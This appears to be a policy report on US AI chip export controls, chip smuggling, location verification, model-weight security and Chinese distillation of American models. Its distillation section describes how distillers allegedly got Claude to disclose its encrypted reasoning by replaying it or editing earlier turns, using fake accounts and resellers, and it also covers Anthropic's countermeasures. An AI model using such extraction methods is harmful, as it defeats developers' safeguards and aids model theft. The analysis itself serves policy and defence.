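The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a licensing system for almost the whole world, which also covered the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this framework.

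The administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has governed those sales since 15 January. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence for such a chip. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip falls below two limits, one on how fast it can move data to and from its memory and the other on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which must be under 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's later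 B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so officials still presume that they will refuse a licence for it.

An exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. The institute doubts that the United States can check what happens to chips once they are in China.

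In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November, or 4% of the possible million. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying H200s because it wants them to use Chinese chips, so China's shortage is partly its own government's choice.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, generally without breaking American law. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping these rentals after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them.

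The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November and adds section 744.24 to the American export regulations. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies anywhere in the world need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s (at 15,800 each) or 330 B200s. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together.

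Developers train the best models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so nobody could train one below this limit. But a Chinese company might still serve customers by renting several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so the rule's main effects are still to come.

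The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally cancels most of the 2025 framework. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. In guidance from 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country.

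Even so, a gap remains inside the United States. In *No Red Flags* (SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. They also believe that more of the restricted chips in China came through the United States than through any other country.

It is unclear how firmly Washington will enforce the new rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must carry it out but may not have wanted it. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had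 not written.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two options for chip controls, trading them away in deals with China or enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two. A government that exchanges chip access for trade concessions gives its rival no particular reason to be careful with AI.

Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the government regulate remote use directly, whereas the November rule does so indirectly by regulating where chips go. It had not become law by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as forthcoming, along with MATCH, a bill aimed at gaps in allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers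 were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and wanted Donald Trump's approval first.

### How many chips get through

The case of the Singaporean company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to keep track of chips after they are sold. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of the chips, but this took several attempts and visits to more warehouses.

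Prosecutors and journalists have found many other suspicious cases. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot rents banned servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, apparently got them from an arm of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

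Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from such cases to estimate total smuggling. Indictments and press investigations pointed to smuggling equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI compute.

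The wide range matters for policy because the number of smuggled chips determines how much stopping smuggling would set back Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that the documented 300,000 equal roughly a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of China's compute at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top, where stopping all smuggling would more than halve Chinese developers' supply.

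An earlier study, CNAS (2025), searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The study called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have or that someone else has already listed. It combined the data with other evidence to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a very wide margin of error.

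Trade statistics can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no one is caught. Importing these chips does not usually break Chinese law, so importers have less reason to hide them than exporters in countries that police the trade. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the difference could come from legal goods that travelled through a third country.

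Nanos and colleagues also look at prices in similar data and find that the average server reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be roughly 220,000 chips in less than a year.

Nanos and colleagues also compare the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centres outside China. From this and from private sources, they conclude that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. The figure is newer than Epoch AI's and many of the chips are probably more powerful than an H100, so it suggests that smuggling grew in 2026. But SemiAnalysis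 sells the data behind the estimate, and outsiders cannot check the private sources.

Chinese companies also rent a large amount of computing power. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, remote access would give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This forecast came out three weeks before the new rule. If the rule worked perfectly, Chinese companies would lose far more computing power than was smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

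Supply was already tightening before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud partners to keep 51% of their business for non-Chinese customers, and that the black market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. A high price suggests that controls are causing scarcity, but it also gives smugglers more reason to take risks. Tighter rules on renting will probably push some demand into smuggling.

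### Chinese production and the compute gap

If the United States closed every other route, China would have to depend on chips from its own factories. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans more powerful chips, larger systems that link many chips, and better software. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could expand.

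SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Huawei's processors. It expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers (discs of silicon, each holding many dies) a month, of which Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. But Huawei would also need enough high-bandwidth memory for the processors, so more wafer capacity would not necessarily mean more finished chips.

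China's largest AI data centres are also smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison is useful for judging how large a training run Huawei could carry out at one site with its own chips, but it is a poor guide to each country's total computing capacity.

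The gap is narrower in national totals. Epoch AI surveyed known AI supercomputers in 2025 and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason to avoid such surveys. Sales figures give a similar ratio. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its separate count of chip sales put the world total above 15 million. If the United States had three quarters of that total, it had about six times as much computing power as China.

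These ratios count chips by location, but Chinese companies also use many chips in other countries. Adding the million H100-equivalents that they reportedly rented in 2026 would cut the American advantage to about four to one, although the figures come from different dates. If China lost both rented and smuggled chips, the ratio for new computing power would move towards the 25 to one that Somala and Bye calculate for the two leading chip companies. It would probably not reach that level, because China has other chipmakers besides Huawei. The United States would therefore still gain a lot from better enforcement of its rules, and China has an equally strong reason to evade them.

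### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while his team used most of its computing to serve customers.

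The most specific claim is that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The Business Times reported this in November 2026, citing unnamed sources. Moonshot could benefit from exaggerating, since it may want Washington to relent or Beijing to help it. But the forecast is plausible because the company depends heavily on rented Nvidia chips.

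Slower releases would increase China's average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each model is two months behind at release and the frontier keeps moving. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model appears, for an average of five. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 14, for an average of eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a similar warning that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

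China is less far behind in AI than its shortage of computing power alone would suggest. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two thirds every year, a country with a sixth of its rival's compute would be about 20 months behind. Recent estimates of China's lag range from under two months to about eight. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by learning from American research and copying American models, which chip controls do not prevent. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so they may not put six times as much computing into each new model as Chinese companies do.

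Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek as proof that scarcity makes developers more efficient. But Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so an American company can adopt them and still have more chips. Efficiency closes the gap with American companies only if Chinese companies keep their best methods secret or if additional chips stop making much difference.

A stronger argument is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by pushing Chinese AI companies to substitute domestic chips for foreign ones. Most of these companies preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's before the controls. Now they have to buy Chinese chips, which gives domestic manufacturers the money and experience to improve. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that analysts expect local companies to take nearly the whole market. But Beijing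 was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022, so the controls sped up this policy but did not create it. Chinese companies could also supply 90% of the market during a severe shortage, because shutting out foreign chips raises the domestic share without adding computing power.

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but the evidence suggests that they delayed China's best models by months and had a larger effect on how many people and companies can use them. Controls are most useful if AGI is only a few years away, because China could not build a full replacement for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in that time. If AGI takes 15 years, the controls may mainly have helped create a Chinese chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict. China's reliance on a Taiwanese factory also affects the risk of war over the island.

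### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help to prove its own location. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a method in 2024 that relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds to return, the chip can be no further away than

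*d* = 300 km × *t* / 2

because light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, claims to have a chip about 30 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. If the chip's reply reaches the server 2 milliseconds after the server sends a signal, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. In practice it would take at least 26 milliseconds, because light travels through optical fibre at two thirds of that speed.

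Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. A smuggler cannot make a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Johor by slowing the signal, but a slow network can cause an honest owner to fail the test. If congestion means a reply from Johor takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which does not rule out Shenzhen. To limit the effect of congestion, the server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. Each millisecond of processing inside the chip also adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance, so the chip has to sign quickly.

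The method works well for distinguishing a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but poorly for a data centre near the Chinese border. It also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could put it on a computer in Johor, which would respond in place of a chip that had gone to China. An owner could also disconnect the chip, though the lack of a response would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

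Location checks would not stop remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. They would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken to China, unless the owners installed new software that made the chips easier to detect.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for its customers that could estimate a chip's location, partly from signal delays. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for restricted chips. Similar technology might one day help countries verify agreements about AI, if they trusted it.

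### Terrorists and rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as closely as uranium so that terrorists and small rogue states can't get them, but rely mainly on the threat of sabotage to restrain major powers. American export controls pursue both aims, since they cover North Korea and Iran but mainly target China.

The number of chips that matters is very different in each case. A terrorist group would only need to run a frontier model that somebody else had published, not train one. A single server with eight H200s has more than a terabyte of memory, enough for many of the largest open models. Controls would have to be almost perfect to keep one such server from a group with money, and the black market already offers thousands. The new limit on remote access, about 760 H200s, would not affect the group. Restricting dangerous models would probably protect against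 terrorists better than restricting chips.

Chip controls can work against a rival state even if many chips get through, as long as the rival's total computing power stays far enough below America's for long enough. The United States has several times China's computing power, so 50,000 extra chips would hardly change the balance.

China also has its own reasons to keep powerful AI from terrorists, and could help by tracking the chips that its companies make and sell. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly cooperated on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even as they built up their own arsenals. But China is unlikely to join a tracking system that the United States also uses to restrict Chinese access to chips.

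Denying chips to China also weakens the deterrent effect of American threats of sabotage. Chinese leaders who believe the controls will leave them permanently behind have less to lose by ignoring such threats, and more reason to attack American projects before the gap grows.

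## Restricting rivals' access to AI models and know-how

Chip controls are less effective if a rival can copy a model that someone else has trained. A rival can acquire a model's abilities in five main ways, and blocking one does little good if the others stay open.

| Route | What blocking it requires | Main cost | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | Very strong security around data centres and staff | Slower work and years of preparation | State hackers, insiders, suppliers |
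| Distilling outputs | Spotting and limiting bulk collection of answers | Lost sales and some blocked honest users | Fake accounts, less careful developers |
| Buying access | Checking who customers are and who owns them | Lost customers and more paperwork | Resellers, shell companies |
| Downloading open weights | Not publishing them | Fewer outside users and researchers | Existing copies, other countries' models |
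| Hiring people or learning methods | Secrecy inside the company | Slower research and fewer recruits | Conversations, job moves, published papers |

### Stealing the weights

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
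| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

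Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report co-written by the security company's chief executive, identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker could get access to the weights.

Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the frontier companies at about level 3, which does not protect them against states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few had started on level 4. If either is right, a major power that made stealing from one of these companies a priority would probably succeed.

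According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began offering the model to a limited set of organisations. The group could reportedly use the model, which is less serious than stealing its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can become a weak point in an AI developer's security.

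Reaching level 5 would take new equipment as well as stricter habits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write down the requirements, calls for data centre standards that developers can update and that do not slow their work more than necessary. Two of the top ten priorities in the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues concern hardware: tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it, so that someone who controls the server cannot read it.

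Because model files are so large, developers can also slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves their networks. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost four months if the company capped outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes a second. A cap that low would be impractical for a model with millions of customers, because the model's answers are outgoing traffic too. It suits models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones a rival would most like to have.

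Chip controls limit how much a rival can gain by stealing a model, because the rival would still need a large number of chips to run thousands of copies of it as researchers.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the replies, so it doesn't need to break into anyone's systems. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model on a huge scale and without permission.

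The most valuable part of a model's reply is the reasoning it writes out before answering. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student scored 80.4% on a benchmark of real programming problems when trained on the full reasoning, but 71.8% when trained only on summaries of it.

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts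 for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The periods differ, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals.

| Developer | Exchanges (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
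|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures measure traffic, which is only a rough guide to how much the developers learned. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges over one ten-day stretch to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a reselling service to collect them.

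Most of the traffic came through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen credit cards. Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning before sending it to customers, who have to return it with their next message so the model can continue where it left off. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the encrypted reasoning, put it into a new conversation and got Claude to write it out in plain text.

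They also allegedly passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, showed customers Claude's answers as if they had come from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This exposed the customers' secrets to an American company. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Requests relayed by DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Blocking distillation will also deprive the United States of this view of what its rivals are doing.

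### The American government's case and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies' complaints in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

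The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters. The commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). After the June accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, said that distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Distillation is common, but that does not explain the fake accounts.

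Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its traffic records. The government's advisory supports the accusations but contains at least one mistake. According to the advisory, the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later models. Large-scale distillation by Chinese companies still seems very likely, because several American developers have reported it and Anthropic describes particular methods in detail.

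It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies consider distillation central to the companies' progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues more cautiously that distillation can help a developer a great deal in an area where it lacks its own training method, but that most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data. EconoTimes points out that the published figures do not measure how much of China's progress came from distillation. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us". That goes too far, since a developer can add its own training to what it has copied, though one that depends on copying has to wait for its competitor to release something first.

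### Defences against distillation

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Attackers used to edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can no longer do this on several recent models, and no account can on the newest two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a distiller cannot continue its collection after Anthropic bans the account.

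Anthropic also uses automated classifiers to detect and block extraction attempts. It has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. On 24 September it resumed charging customers for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

Restricting access also burdens honest customers, some of whom had to rewrite their software. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could still be up to 100,000 out of every 100 million. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away traffic. An AI developer that does nothing keeps that revenue, so it has a reason to leave the problem to others.

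Even a 99% reduction may not be enough. It would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's research found that fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected could still bring large gains. Distillers can also switch models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

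The three agencies recommend that companies share information about attackers and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that models trained on the stolen data perform worse. But a company could mistake an honest customer for a distiller and secretly give them poor answers. In June, Anthropic had apologised for launching Fable 5 with safeguards that users could not see. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), it said hidden safeguards were quicker to deploy but called them "the wrong tradeoff".

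If these defences hold and other American companies adopt them, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen in 2027 by roughly as much as distillation had been narrowing it. But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect only weeks after the defences, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

### Checking customers and releasing to defenders first

A developer that wants to keep rivals from buying access can check customers' location, ownership or nationality. Checking location is easy, but rivals can get around it by buying through a reseller in Singapore. Checking ownership takes more work and can miss shell companies. Checking nationality means asking every user for identity documents.

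Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user does not provide it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it misses resellers and users whom Anthropic does not notice, and the transfer stations show that many got through.

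A developer can also offer a dangerous model only to selected customers, beginning with those who defend computer systems. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three forms of this approach. Developers would promote models with lower-risk hacking skills to everyone and control who gets medium-risk ones. They would refuse access by default to models that can hack as well as a major state, with exceptions for a few trusted defenders.

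Limited release seems to have protected Anthropic's most capable models from distillation. When the company published its September report, it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the general public. Distillers who work through thousands of fake accounts need a service that anyone can sign up for.

This gives defenders limited time. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking, so defenders who get a new model two months before the public might have eight or nine months before anyone can download something similar. A software company could find and fix many flaws in that time. A hospital with old equipment and no security team would struggle to, and is also unlikely to be on a list of trusted users. IAPS therefore wants governments to offer such organisations grants, training and direct help.

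Selective release also lets a few American companies and officials decide which foreign governments and businesses can use the best tools to protect themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little influence over these decisions. It adds that attention to frontier models could distract organisations from basic security such as login controls. A short briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that inconsistent controls could leave the United States and its allies with fewer chances to strengthen their defences before adversaries catch up.

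### Open weights

A company can switch off a closed model, but it cannot withdraw one whose weights it has published, because other people have already copied the weights and can run the model on their own computers without an internet connection. They can also train the model further and remove its safeguards. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can ask people to delete their copies but cannot force them to do so.

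Closing American open-weight models would deny China very little. By Raschka's measure, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 12 weeks behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, so Chinese developers already have a better model. They might still learn something from how Amazon built Ergo, but American researchers, small companies and allies who want to run models on their own machines would lose much more from the closure. Many of them would probably switch to Chinese models, which ABC News reports are already gaining users in the United States.

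Denying China the closed models matters more. Perfect denial would keep China at least as far behind the best American abilities as it is now, which is two to eight months. The gap might become much larger, because years of distillation and learning from American research have helped China narrow it. A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, or if AI is about to speed up its own development. But the Chinese government would still have capable AI, because China already has strong models and the people to improve them.

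For terrorists and small states, the best openly available model matters more than the best American one. Even if the United States closed all its models, a criminal could still download Kimi, a Chinese model. Keeping dangerous abilities out of open models therefore requires China's cooperation.

### People and methods

Developers also guard their methods, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress has the same effect as almost tripling the number of chips. A rival that learned a year's worth of American secrets could therefore offset much of its chip shortage.

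Methods are harder to protect than weights because an important idea may fit into a few sentences, which an employee can give away in conversation without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts they consulted considered human spying and careless staff highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to major states. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

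The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee only what they need to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, matching the five for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds network barriers and programmes to catch disloyal staff. The top two could require sealed facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Such measures would make it harder for researchers to learn from one another. This would slow research, which is a serious drawback for a country trying to stay ahead. Some researchers would also refuse to work under those conditions and might take what they know elsewhere.

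Gekker and colleagues include government background checks for staff with sensitive access among their ten most cost-effective priorities. Vetting can catch a spy before a company hires one, but it can't stop employees from taking what they know to a new job. China also doesn't depend on recruiting Americans. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Given time and enough chips for experiments, researchers in China could probably work out many of the methods that American companies keep secret.

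### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newly launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users' access to both models to be sure of complying.

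The government used its existing power over exports. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule makes some sense for a company with a few hundred engineers and a secret manufacturing process, but it requires an online service to know the nationality of every user. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and advised companies to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

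Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

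Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Other developers therefore could not tell what they had to do to avoid similar restrictions.

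The government can evidently restrict a closed model much faster than it can restrict chips. The November rule on renting chips gave existing data centres 90 days to adjust, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access on the day the company announced the order. This speed depends on one company controlling the model, so the same order would not have restricted a model whose weights were already public.

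The legal basis for using the order more widely is less settled. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to new models, and explicitly did not require a licence. OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. Congress has not set out when officials may stop a release or how a company can appeal, so the rules can change with each case.

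China probably lost little from the shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, and they could reach the models through resellers before and after the shutdown. The three security agencies said in September that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

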